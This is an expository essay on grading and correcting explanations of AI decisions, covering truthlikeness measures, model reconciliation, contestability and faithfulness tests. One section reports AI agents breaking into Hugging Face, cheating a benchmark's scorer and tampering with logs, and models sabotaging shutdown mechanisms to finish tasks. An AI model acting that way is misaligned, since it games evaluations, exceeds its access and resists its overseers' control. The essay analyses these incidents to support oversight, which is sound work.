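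Popper's definition gives an odd result for the benefits claim. The explanation "all four features mattered" should rank below "A, B and C mattered, and D did not", because it repeats the mistake about C, the late form, and adds one about D, the foreign account. But only the better explanation implies the falsehood "C mattered and D did not", and only the worse one implies the truth "if C mattered, so did D". Popper's definition therefore can't rank them.

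Counting only a theory's true consequences, as Popper was tempted to do, is a poor measure of closeness to the truth, because adding anything to a false theory would then make it count as closer. For example, the false claim that there are nine planets would count as closer to the truth if we added that they are all made of green cheese.

In *Some Remarks on Popper's Qualitative Criterion of Verisimilitude*, Fine (2019) defends Popper's original definition of closeness to the truth as a Pareto criterion, under which one option beats another only if it is better in some respect and worse in none. That may be a reasonable requirement for a definition, but it doesn't help a caseworker choose between two explanations with different faults.

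Popper later admitted that his definition had failed, but he thought people could go on using the idea without one. Johansson (2016), in *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness*, agrees. If a bus leaves at 18.30, someone who says 18.40 is closer to the truth than someone who says 19.00, and nobody needs a formula to see it. He compares formal measures to indexes of poverty or corruption, which are weighted sums of chosen factors. People can argue about which index is best only because they already have a rough idea of what corruption is. The measures below can be treated the same way. A caseworker can see without an index that an explanation with one mistake is better than one with that mistake and another. She might need an index only when she has to compare an omission with an error.

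### Niiniluoto's measure

After 1974, several philosophers began measuring closeness to the truth by comparing possibilities instead of counting consequences. Four yes-or-no verdicts on what mattered give 16 possible combinations, which are separate from the 16 possible benefits claims. A combination's distance from the truth is the share of its four verdicts that are wrong. An explanation leaves open every combination consistent with it, so "B mattered" leaves open eight, and an explanation with all four verdicts leaves open one.

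Niiniluoto's min-sum measure then gives an explanation *h* the score

Tr(*h*) = 1 − [γ · min(*h*) + λ · sum(*h*)]

- min(*h*) is the distance between the truth and the closest combination that *h* leaves open. It is 0 for every true explanation, so this term captures approximate truth.
- sum(*h*) is the total distance of all the combinations that *h* leaves open, divided by the total for all 16, which is 8. It grows when an explanation says less, especially if it leaves open possibilities far from the truth.
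- γ and λ are positive numbers that set how heavily to penalize error and missing information.

For "B mattered", the least distance is 0. The statement leaves eight combinations open, and each of the other three verdicts is wrong in four of them. These 12 errors of ¼ each add up to 3, so the normalized sum is 3/8, or 0.375. For "A, B and C mattered, and D did not", the least distance is 0.25 and the normalized sum is 0.25/8, or about 0.03.

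If γ and λ are both ½, "B mattered" scores 0.81 and the explanation with one error scores 0.86. Raising γ to 1 while keeping λ at ½ leaves "B mattered" at 0.81 but lowers the other score to 0.73. The order reverses once γ exceeds 1.375 times λ.

### How heavily to penalize error

Scores for some other statements help show which weights are sensible. The last column gives a rival measure from Tichý and Graham Oddie, which is the average share of correct verdicts across the combinations that a statement leaves open.

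| Statement | Min-sum, γ = λ = ½ | Min-sum, γ = 1, λ = ½ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B mattered, C and D did not | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A, B and C mattered, D did not | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| B mattered | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| C mattered | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| C and D mattered | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| C or D mattered | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Each feature mattered or did not (a tautology) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

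With equal weights, the false statement "C mattered" scores higher than the tautology, and adding a second falsehood about D does not lower the score. Both statements rule out many possibilities, which raises their scores even though the true possibility is among those ruled out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a similar oddity in a version that averages the two terms without normalizing the sum. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, "cold, dry and still" counts as closer to the truth than "cold and dry".

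An overseer deciding a single claim should not accept this. If she hears only that the late form mattered, she may check the postmark, find that the form was on time, and wrongly cancel the fraud review. If she hears nothing, she at least knows that she has to look for herself. If she therefore requires "C mattered" to score below the tautology, γ must be more than 1.5 times λ. With any such weights, "B mattered", which is true but partial, scores above the fuller explanation with one error in four. An investigator, for whom a false lead mainly wastes time, could reasonably choose a lower γ.

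The average measure has no weights to set, and it scores the fuller explanation, which has one error, above "B mattered", by 0.75 to 0.63. Cevolani and Festa reached an equivalent measure from a simple count, the number of right verdicts minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of features. This gives 0.5 for the fuller explanation and 0.25 for "B mattered". They then extended the count to vaguer statements such as "A or B mattered", and proved that the result is always twice the average measure minus 1. A more general form of their count multiplies the number of wrong verdicts by a factor φ, and if φ is more than 2, "B mattered" scores higher. Using the average measure is therefore also a choice, because it treats a wrong verdict as exactly as bad as a right one is good.

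Min-sum and the average measure also disagree about vague falsehoods. Cevolani and Festa think "C or D mattered" is better than "C mattered" because it conveys less false information. Niiniluoto objected that the vaguer statement is no closer to being true and tells people less. Cevolani and Festa concede that intuitions are unclear here.

A stronger objection to the average measure is that it sometimes scores a true statement lower than a vaguer one. "A or C mattered" scores 0.50, while the weaker statement "A, B or C mattered" scores 0.52. D'Alfonso (2011), in *On Quantifying Semantic Information*, counted how often this happens with three yes-or-no facts. Of the 2,187 pairs of true statements in which one implies the other, the stronger statement scored lower in 366. A company whose explanations were graded this way could sometimes improve its grade by making them vaguer. Under min-sum,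 making a true explanation vaguer never raises its score.

### Weighting the verdicts by purpose

Suppose another explanation is wrong about the foreign account instead of the late form: "A, B and D mattered, and C did not." It also has one error in four, so with equal weights it gets the same score of 0.86. But if an overseer wants to know whether the system discriminates against people with ties abroad, only the mistake about the foreign account affects the answer.

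D'Alfonso suggests giving the basic facts unequal weights that add up to 1, for instance because a person can do more with one fact than with another. If the overseer gives the verdict on D a weight of ½ and the other three verdicts ⅙ each, the scores with γ = λ = ½ become:

| Explanation | Equal verdict weights | D weighted ½ |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C mattered, D did not | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| B mattered | 0.81 | 0.79 |
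| A, B and D mattered, C did not | 0.86 | 0.72 |

Wrongly blaming the foreign account is now worse than leaving it out. Niiniluoto describes a more radical option, in which the target is the complete truth about only the essential factors. Closeness to this target is called "essesimilitude". If the foreign account were the only essential factor, "B mattered" would add nothing to an explanation's closeness to the target.

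D'Alfonso points out a difficulty with unequal weights, which is that two explanations with one wrong verdict each seem to contain the same amount of falsehood, whichever verdict is wrong. A weighted score therefore measures how much an error would matter to a particular overseer, as well as how far the explanation is from the truth. The overseer can use the score only if she knows whose purposes the weights reflect. If the company that sells the system sets them, it can give the verdict on foreign accounts a weight close to zero.

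One weight per feature is also too crude for a discrimination check. The penalty is the same whether an explanation wrongly indicates that the system uses foreign accounts or wrongly indicates that it doesn't. The first mistake can be expensive, but a test would correct it. Nobody is likely to test for the second, because the feature appears to be unused. An office checking for discrimination therefore needs separate penalties for the two mistakes.

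### Scoring an explanation without knowing the truth

All these scores compare an explanation with the truth, which the overseer usually doesn't know. In the benefits office, she can find it by resubmitting the claim four times, leaving out a different feature each time. If she can't run every test, she can estimate the score by calculating it for each possible truth and averaging the results, weighted by how probable each truth is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this expected truthlikeness and credits the idea to Niiniluoto.

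Suppose the caseworker has tested A, B and C but not D, the foreign account, and thinks there is a 20% chance that D mattered. With all weights equal, "A and B mattered, and C and D did not" scores 1 if she is right about D and 0.86 if she is wrong, so its expected score is 0.97. "A and B mattered, and C did not" scores 0.98 whether or not D mattered. She should therefore leave D out unless she can reduce her chance of being wrong about it to less than one in nine.

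### The objection from language

David Miller raised a deeper problem. The number of errors these measures count depends on the vocabulary used to state the facts.

Suppose an auditor drops the verdict "C mattered" and replaces it with "A and C are alike", which means that both mattered or neither did. No information is lost, because anyone who knows whether A mattered and whether A and C are alike can work out whether C mattered. In this vocabulary, the truth is that A mattered, B mattered, A and C are not alike, and D did not matter. Now take two false explanations:

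| Explanation | Errors in the original vocabulary | Errors in the auditor's vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Only B mattered | 1 (A) | 2 (A; whether A and C are alike) |
| Only B and C mattered | 2 (A and C) | 1 (A) |

With γ = λ = ½, an explanation that gives all four verdicts scores 0.86 with one error and 0.72 with two, so the two explanations swap scores when the vocabulary changes, although the system and the claim stay the same. Changing the vocabulary apparently changes a statement's distance from the truth without changing whether it is true.

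Logically, "A and C are alike" is no more artificial than "C mattered". Someone who grew up with the auditor's vocabulary would have to define "C mattered" as "A mattered if and only if A and C are alike", which has the same form as the definition of "A and C are alike".

Philosophers have developed two replies. One is that only terms that correspond to real divisions in the world should count when measuring distance from the truth. David Armstrong, for example, thought that we learn which terms these are from developed science. Critics answer that nobody could then estimate closeness to the truth before knowing the right terms. Defenders can reply that there is also evidence about which terms are right, such as whether a property takes part in causal relations. Britton (2004), in *The problem of verisimilitude and counting partially identical properties*, also argues that the solution needs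 a basis in metaphysics, and that Eric Barnes's attempt to solve the problem by considering what people can know fails.

Tichý replied instead that the two vocabularies do not express the same propositions. The truth and "only B mattered" are neighbours in the original vocabulary, where they differ in one verdict, but they differ in two in the auditor's. If a possibility is partly defined by its neighbours, the two vocabularies describe different sets of possibilities, and there is no contradiction. The serious drawback is that a caseworker and an auditor with different vocabularies could no longer compare their results.

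An overseer can choose the vocabulary that is easier to test. She can find out whether C mattered with one test, resubmitting the claim without the late form. To find out whether A and C are alike, she has to combine the results of two tests. The original vocabulary also matches the scoring table, which gives points for a late form but none for likeness between features. These are good reasons to count errors in the original terms, and they resemble the reply that real causal properties should come first.

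An explanation can still include comparisons. The income mismatch, which records whether the form and the tax records agree, belongs in the explanation because the system scores it. If the office replaced the table with a neural network that received the two income figures separately, somebody would have to find out whether the network compares them before explaining a decision by a "mismatch". The same problem arises on a larger scale with images, where an explanation can describe either individual pixels or recognisable objects.

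The score also depends on the length of the list. If the company adds six irrelevant features, such as the claimant's web browser, and correctly reports that none of them mattered, an explanation with one error has one wrong verdict in ten instead of one in four. Its score rises from 0.86 to 0.95, although the caseworker has learned nothing useful from the additions.

An office that wants to compare explanations should therefore fix the list of features before anyone sees the explanations. The list should contain features that the system reads or can be shown to compute, described in terms the overseer can check against the file. If a different but equally reasonable list would reverse a ranking, the office should treat the two explanations as tied. Changing the vocabulary can't make a true explanation false, so the objection applies only to rankings based on distance from the truth.

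## Explanations that correct a mistake

Overseers often ask for an explanation when they already have something wrong. When the faulty data feed doubles the benefits office's fraud reviews, a manager who asks why more claimants are cheating has misdescribed what happened. A caseworker who thinks that a foreign bank account adds points misunderstands the system. If the "address change" on a claim is only a clerk's correction of a street name, the decision itself is wrong. An explanation can help correct any of these mistakes. The first requires changing the description of the event, the second the overseer's beliefs about the system, and the third the decision and sometimes the system as well.

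### Correcting the description of what happened

The standard philosophical example comes from astronomy. Kepler's third law states that *t*²/*a*³ is the same for every planet, where *t* is the time the planet takes to go round the sun and *a* is half the longest diameter of its elliptical orbit. Newton's theory gives a slightly different result:

*t*²/*a*³ = 4π² / *G*(*m* + *M*)

Here *m* is the planet's mass, *M* is the sun's mass and *G* is the gravitational constant. Since planets have different masses, the ratio varies slightly between them. Jupiter has about 1/1,047 of the sun's mass, so its ratio is 1,047/1,048 of the value for a planet with almost no mass, or about 0.1% lower. On an orbit the size of Jupiter's, which takes nearly 12 years, the difference is about two days. For the Earth, the ratio is only about 0.0003% lower.

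Newton's theory contradicts Kepler's law, but it also shows why the law is nearly right. Popper wrote in 1957 that Newton's theory "corrects them while explaining them", where "them" means the laws of Kepler and Galileo. Niiniluoto turns the remark into a definition. An explanation is approximate if it yields a statement *E′* close to the original *E*, and corrective if *E′* is also more accurate than *E*.

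The accuracy condition matters because the theory may be wrong. Niiniluoto mentions the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who thinks that the working laws of applied physics are often highly accurate, while strict predictions from fundamental theories are further from the truth. The same caution applies to surrogate models. If the two-question surrogate yields approval but the office's log shows a document request, the log is right and the surrogate has failed. Anyone who wants to use an explanation to correct a record needs separate evidence that the record is wrong, such as the raw figures from the data feed.

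Frank Hindriks connects this kind of correction with contrast. Suppose an idealized theory implies *E*, and a version with fewer simplifications implies *E′*. One can then ask "Why *E′* rather than *E*?" and answer with whatever the first theory left out. In Kepler's case the answer is the planet's mass. A caseworker who relied on the two-question surrogate could ask why the office requested documents rather than approving the claim, and learn that late forms add a point. She would then know the right outcome and why she had expected the wrong one. Hindriks, as Niiniluoto reports, doesn't require either theory or either consequence to be close to the truth, but an overseer needs the new statement to be more accurate than the old one.

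Some descriptions are too inaccurate for this treatment. As van Fraassen makes explicit, a why-question presupposes that its topic is true. The manager's question about cheating claimants presupposes a rise in cheating that never happened, so an answer such as "because rents have gone up" would reinforce the mistake. The explainer should reject the question, state what did happen and explain that. By Niiniluoto's definition, this explanation isn't even an approximate explanation of the manager's *E*, because the true statement is too far from *E*.

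### Two revised accounts of what AI agents did

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI reported that the agents did so to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called for deeper investigations of such incidents to find out what "motives" drove the agents' behaviour and how training and deployment had produced those motives.

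METR then investigated this incident together with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to the summary in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, their report of 26 August concluded instead that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the benchmark, ExploitGym, implemented its scorer, the program that decides whether a solution counts. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole benchmark. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting their cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs. Because they already had a universal cheat, the agents would have had less use for stolen answers than for knowledge of the scorer.

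In the corrected explanation, the agents still broke in, but for a different purpose, and that affects what an overseer should do next. If the agents had been after the answers, storing the answers somewhere safer might have removed the reason for the attack. It would do little to stop agents that are trying to learn how the scorer works.

The new account is still a reconstruction. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, and 7% of the transcripts they examined were fakes, so they could not rely on a transcript to show what an agent had done. The account gives a better-supported motive, but it doesn't answer METR's other question of how training and deployment led to that motive.

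The other case began with Palisade Research, which gave language models a simple task and warned them that their machine might shut down before they finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism, which could be described as an attempt to preserve themselves. In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda re-examined the experiment in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They read the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that it was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance stopped.

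This is good evidence against describing Gemini's behaviour as a drive to survive at any cost. It is weaker evidence that ambiguity was the whole cause. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* proposed that the model recognises that avoiding shutdown helps with many goals, but doesn't consider this reason enough to override an explicit instruction. If so, the resistance should also stop once the instruction is explicit, so the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

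Results from other models also limit the correction. Palisade's original post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, had already tried four prompts of increasing clarity. The clearest stated that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Clearer instructions reduced the resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models but did not always end it. In a later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Palisade ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to complete the task. Resistance depended on the strength and clarity of the instruction and on its position. Models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions, than in the user's message.

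The most defensible description is therefore that these models sometimes block a shutdown to finish a task. This corrects the claim that "the model wants to survive", but it is not reassuring. An operator who blamed the problem entirely on unclear wording might only rewrite the prompt. If some models resist even clear instructions, she also needs a way to shut them down that they can't interfere with.

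### Correcting the overseer's picture of the system

Often the overseer knows what the system did but finds it strange because she is wrong about how the system works. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, propose explaining a plan by correcting the person's model of the planner. Their example is the Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, because otherwise it may topple over. A person directing it may not know this. The two models differ in three statements:

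| Statement | Robot's model | Person's model |
|---|---|---|
| Moving requires a tucked arm | Yes | No |
| Moving requires a lowered torso | Yes | No |
| Tucking the arm also lowers the torso | Yes | No |

The robot has to carry a block to another place. A program can find the explanation in four steps:

1. It computes the best plan in the robot's model, which is to pick up the block, tuck the arm, move and put the block down.
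2. It evaluates this plan in the person's model. There, tucking the arm is a wasted step, so a shorter plan looks better and the robot's behaviour needs explaining.
3. It changes one statement in the person's model at a time, always to match the robot's model, and checks whether the robot's plan has become the best one.
4. It returns the smallest set of changes that achieves this.

Here the person needs to learn only that moving requires a tucked arm. They can then see that no shorter plan would work. The explanation is contrastive, even though nobody had to name a foil, because it shows that the plan is at least as good as every alternative. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation with this property complete.

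The smallest complete explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Suppose she later finds out that moving also requires a lowered torso. She still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers it, so she now expects a separate crouching step, and the robot's plan looks impossible to her. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can undo it. Here, a monotonic explanation needs two corrections, such as that moving requires a tucked arm and that tucking the arm lowers the torso. The program could also list every difference between the models, which is safe and easy to compute, but for a real system the list could be very long.

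The method relies on two large assumptions. The first is that the program has the person's model, written in the same planning language as the robot's. In practice, the program would have to infer what she believes, and it might be wrong. The second is that she can work out the best plan from her corrected model as well as the planner can.

A minimal correction also leaves in place any false belief that doesn't affect the decision being explained. Suppose a caseworker wrongly thinks that late forms score nothing and that foreign accounts score 1 point. She expects the office to approve a claim with an address change and a late form, but it requests documents. The smallest correction is to tell her that late forms add a point. This explains the decision completely, but she still believes that the system penalises foreign accounts. That is acceptable for this claim, but she needs the second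 correction too if she has to predict or audit the system's decisions.

### What people do with a correction

The shortest written correction may not cause the smallest change in a person's beliefs. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) gave participants contradictions about everyday matters, such as a rule that worried people find it difficult to concentrate and a worried person who had no difficulty concentrating. A reader can resolve this by rejecting the fact (the person wasn't really worried) or by changing the rule (worried people with good coping strategies can still concentrate).

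In the first study, 62 people explained such contradictions themselves, and 83% of the explanations that the researchers could classify changed the rule. In the second, 60 people received an explanation that supposedly came from a trustworthy source, and 86% of their revisions changed a rule or several statements at once. Vasileiou and colleagues count these revisions as larger than necessary, because a general rule supports more conclusions than a single fact. But they acknowledge that a standard theory of belief revision treats giving up the rule or the fact as equally valid, so the share of revisions that count as larger than necessary depends partly on how that is defined.

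The third study is more convincing because the researchers replaced the general rules with statements about individual people and counted how many of those statements the 60 participants changed.

| Problem | Changes needed | Average changes made |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, contradicted | 1 | 2.14 |
| Two rules, one contradicted | 1 | 2.87 |
| Two rules, both contradicted | 2 at most | 3.81 |

About two-thirds of the classifiable answers changed more statements than necessary. In *Human-Aware Belief Revision*, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024) had already connected this pattern to model reconciliation, which usually aims to change the person's model as little as possible. They suggest that systems may have to allow for larger revisions.

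An overseer may overcorrect after such an explanation. A caseworker who learns that one "address change" was a clerical error might start to ignore address changes in general. An explainer could guard against this by adding what remains true, here that a real change of address still scores 2 points. The studies did not involve AI decisions, so researchers still need to test whether caseworkers overcorrect like this and whether the extra sentence helps.

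A true explanation of a system can also create a false belief about the world. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked people to advise a friend, Tom, who wants a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. The third group saw this prediction with a counterfactual for each of nine factors, for instance that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they would recommend that Tom try to earn more by getting an office plant, taking an advanced degree and so on.

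Participants who had seen counterfactuals gave higher ratings than both other groups. They were not significantly more likely than the prediction-only group to expect that people with office plants earn more. The counterfactuals therefore seem to have changed participants' beliefs about what causes a higher salary, not just about what predicts one. This first experiment had 93 participants and found a fairly small effect.

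The second experiment, with 271 participants, replicated the effect and tested a remedy. About half of the participants also read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor correlated with a higher salary need not cause it. Among people who saw counterfactuals, the note significantly lowered the ratings, which were then not significantly different from those of the groups without counterfactuals. With about 45 people per group, this doesn't show that the note removed the effect entirely. Still, a benefits office could easily attach a short note to every counterfactual.

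People can also misread the explanation itself. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a system that scored applications for a higher credit limit. The participants read three explanations of one applicant's score: a list of feature importances, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the score would change if one feature varied. They mostly understood what each explanation showed, but when they wanted information it did not contain, they tended to invent a way to get it. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important. That assumption would be wrong in the benefits office, where removing the address change alone would have led to a document request, even though the income mismatch scores more points.

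More information did not reliably correct misreadings. When the researchers displayed all three explanations side by side, some participants used one to confirm what they had misread in another. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably help either, because it never pointed out what was wrong with the original inference. One participant read about feature importance and still insisted on inferring it from the curves.

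Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first checks whether the current explanation can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot states why not and then shows an explanation that can. They compared this full version with a chatbot that only stated the limits and with no chatbot at all, in an online study of 316 people. After practising on two sample applicants, the participants answered questions about two new ones without the chatbot. For six of the ten questions, the right answer was that the explanation did not contain the information. These are the shares of those six questions that participants got right:

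| Explanation | No chatbot | Limits only | Limits and a suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Participants did better on the four questions that the explanation did answer, rising from 67.6% to 80.4% for feature importance with the full version. If the chatbot had merely taught them to answer "cannot tell" more often, they should have done worse on those questions. The online study had no group that received the additional explanations without a statement of limits, so the claim that such explanations are not enough on their own rests on the nine interviews. The test also came right after the practice, so it doesn't show how long the correction lasts. Even with the full version, participants got more than a third of the six questions wrong.

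These results favour corrections that identify the mistaken inference, explain why it fails and supply the information the person was looking for. Basic model reconciliation only supplies the information. A program might also predict which mistake a person is likely to make and tailor its explanation to that mistake, but this would require evidence that its predictions are right.

### Correcting the decision

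An explanation can also help someone replace a bad decision with a better one. A simple example is constraint satisfaction, where a person or program must choose values for several variables without breaking any rule. The survey *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) describes work by O'Callaghan, O'Sullivan and Freuder, who wanted explanations to provide "the basis for moving forward in the problem-solving process". Their corrective explanation is a reassignment of values, and they give an algorithm that finds the shortest such explanation.

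Suppose a caseworker tries to schedule an in-person interview on Wednesday for a claimant who needs an interpreter. Neither interpreter is available, because Ana works only on Mondays and Ben works only by phone. An ordinary explanation would list the conflicting choices and rules. A corrective one would be "Change the meeting to a phone call, and Ben can interpret." If the interview room is free only on Wednesdays, the algorithm would not suggest moving the meeting to Monday. But the correction relies on the rules being accurate. If Ben has recently started working in person, the caseworker doesn't need to change anything.

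Decisions about people are harder to correct, because the parties may disagree about whether there is a mistake. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse from contestation. Someone seeking recourse accepts the decision and wants to know what to change in her life to get a better one, while someone contesting a decision thinks it may be wrong and looks for evidence to overturn it. The same counterfactual can serve both purposes. "The office would have requested documents if your address had not changed" is useless as advice to a claimant who has already moved, but it shows a claimant who never moved which entry to dispute.

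Freiesleben and colleagues define a wrong decision by the decision maker's own standards. Suppose the benefits office replaces its scoring table with a model that estimates the probability of fraud, and opens a review if the estimate is above a threshold *τ* of 30%. A review is normatively incorrect if the claimant did not commit fraud, and epistemically incorrect if her true features don't justify a probability above 30%, whether or not she committed fraud. An office that accepts a threshold also accepts some normatively incorrect reviews, but the threshold doesn't excuse epistemically incorrect ones.

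They identify three kinds of evidence that should lead the office to reverse a decision:

| Evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| An incorrect feature value that changed the decision | The recorded address change was a clerical correction, and without it the estimate falls from 40% to 20% |
| Predictive multiplicity, meaning that equally well-supported models disagree about this person | Another model, just as accurate and just as reasonable, estimates 25% |
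| Neglected evidence that overrules the prediction | An audit has already confirmed that the claimant reported her income correctly |

Standard explanations such as LIME don't provide this evidence. In one of Freiesleben and colleagues' examples, LIME indicates that asking for more money would have improved an applicant's chance of getting a loan. She may reasonably find this absurd, but that shows only that the model's estimates are off somewhere near her case, and the refusal could still be right.

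This criticism is fair if someone presents an explanation as proof of an error. A caseworker can still use an explanation to choose which facts to check. In a file with hundreds of entries, she might otherwise miss the incorrect one. The proof then comes from the file or the claimant.

Holding decision makers to their own standards makes contestation easier to apply, because the claimant and the office don't have to agree on ethics first. It also limits what a claimant can achieve. Suppose the office intends to penalise late forms. A seriously ill claimant who sends her form in late has no incorrect entry to point to. She objects to the rule itself, so someone would have to change the system to help her.

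### Repairing the system

In explanatory debugging, one of the interactive approaches that Xuan and colleagues list, an overseer uses explanations to find and repair faults in a model. The system presents its reasons for a decision, the overseer marks a reason as wrong, and somebody adjusts the model, for example by changing a weight, removing a feature, or correcting the training data and retraining. The explanation can reveal a fault even when the output is correct, if the system reached it for a bad reason. The networks that detected a respiratory infection partly from the side labels on X-rays had this kind of fault. A radiologist who noticed it could ask the developers to cover the labels and retrain the networks.

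The benefits office could remove the point for late forms. To check the effect, the manager compares the old and new decisions on all 16 possible claims. Only two decisions change, both from a document request to approval, and these are the two the two-question surrogate got wrong. The repair therefore makes the surrogate accurate. Here the overseer has changed the system to fit her view of what should count, whereas elsewhere the explanation has to fit the system.

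The repair depends on a faithful explanation. Suppose the manager has only the surrogate that scores foreign accounts in place of address changes. She objects to the points for foreign accounts and orders the developers to remove them, but they find nothing to remove because the system never used foreign accounts. If they retrain the model without that feature anyway, everyone may believe the retraining fixed a problem, even though address changes still count as much as before.

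The overseer's judgement can also be wrong. A caseworker who believes that people with foreign accounts tend to cheat might report it as a fault when the explanation doesn't mention such accounts. If the office let her "correct" the model, it would build her prejudice into later decisions. Before anyone changes a weight, the office therefore needs a reason to think the current one is wrong, such as case outcomes, medical evidence or a legal rule. It also needs to compare the model's decisions with and without the change.

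### When correction becomes persuasion

Suppose a caseworker believes that only address changes and income mismatches score points. The office requests documents for a claim with an address change, a late form and a foreign account, which scores 3. She expected approval, because in her picture the claim scores 2. Two different corrections would make the decision seem right to her:

- Late forms add 1 point.
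- Foreign accounts add 1 point.

Each correction changes one of her beliefs, and either one makes the document request follow from what she believes, but only the correction about late forms is true. If a program only has to find a change that makes the decision look right, it could give either correction. A company that would rather not discuss the effect of late forms on ill claimants could choose the false one.

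Chakraborti and colleagues require every change to bring the person's model closer to the planner's. The program may add only statements that the planner's model contains and remove only those it doesn't. Without this constraint, model reconciliation could select a false explanation if that were the smallest change that made the person agree.

The constraint keeps the explanation faithful to the system, but the system may be wrong about the world. The faulty data feed, for example, puts an income mismatch on record for an honest claimant. A caseworker who knows the claimant's payslips correctly believes there is no mismatch. Reconciliation in the usual direction would change her belief to match the faulty record. Chakraborti and colleagues allow her to reply and have the planner's model changed. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) allows for this formally by separating what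 is true from what the agent believes. The agent may know only part of the truth or hold false beliefs, and the user can correct it.

Belle makes the simplifying assumption that what the user knows is true. This works in the payslip example but fails for the caseworker who distrusts people with foreign accounts. When the person and the system disagree about a claimant, neither is automatically right, so settling the disagreement requires evidence from outside both models, such as the payslips.

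In model reconciliation, an explanation succeeds when it makes the system's plan look best to the person. That suits a user who only wants to know why a robot tucks in its arm, but an overseer also has to notice when the plan is bad. An office that judged explanations by how often caseworkers ended up agreeing with the system would reward persuasion. A better test would include some wrong decisions and check whether caseworkers still reject them after reading the explanation.

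The caseworker can check the two corrections if the office lets her resubmit the claim. Without the late form, the claim scores 2 and the system approves it. Without the foreign account, it still scores 3 and the system requests documents, so the correction about foreign accounts can't be right. If she can't run this test, she has to trust the correction. In the second study by Vasileiou and colleagues, explanations from a supposedly trustworthy source often led people to revise a general rule, so a false correction could affect how she handles many later claims.

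## Tests of whether an explanation matches the model

A caseworker who can resubmit a claim can check an explanation herself. Most overseers can't do that for every decision, so they rely on earlier tests of the explanation method. Researchers have four main tests, and a good result means something different in each. They can compare a surrogate's outputs with the model's, plant a known reason and see whether the explanation mentions it, change the factor an explanation cites and run the model again, or measure whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's other decisions.

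### Comparing outputs

The easiest test to run is fidelity, which measures how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's. When the outputs are numbers instead of categories, researchers often use R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. R² is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate that does only as well as always giving the average.

A surrogate can match a model's outputs for different reasons. The surrogate that scores foreign accounts in place of address changes reproduces every past decision of the benefits office. A measure called ShapGAP is meant to catch such cases by comparing feature attributions instead of outputs. For the claim with all four features, SHAP assigns them 2, 3, 1 and 0 points in the real system and 0, 3, 1 and 2 in the surrogate. Both lists add up to 6, but the distance between them is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8.

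Even this test can fail, because SHAP has to fill in the features it removes. If the software fills them in only from past claims that match the features it keeps, the address change and the foreign account always appear together. The system and the surrogate then give the same score on every claim the software tries, so the gap between their attributions is zero. To detect the difference between them, the software has to try combinations that never occurred in past claims, such as an address change without a foreign account.

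A surrogate can also match a network's predictions closely and still be much less accurate than the network. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate's R² against the network was 0.92. The network had an R² of 0.87 against the actual costs, but the surrogate had only 0.67. An ordinary linear model trained directly on the costs did better than the surrogate, with an R² of 0.78. Part of the gap between the two linear models probably comes from the network's own errors. If those errors had no linear relation to the features, the two models would have performed about equally well.

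In a second test, Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian house values, leaving out the areas with the highest and lowest incomes. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 for both middle and the highest incomes. It predicted house values less accurately than the network for middle incomes but more accurately for the highest. An overseer who knew only the fidelity score could not have told which of the two was more accurate.

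### Planting a known reason

Nobody fully knows why a large neural network made a decision, so researchers sometimes build test cases where they know part of the reason. Jacovi and colleagues did this by adding artificial markers to their training texts. With language models, researchers usually add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

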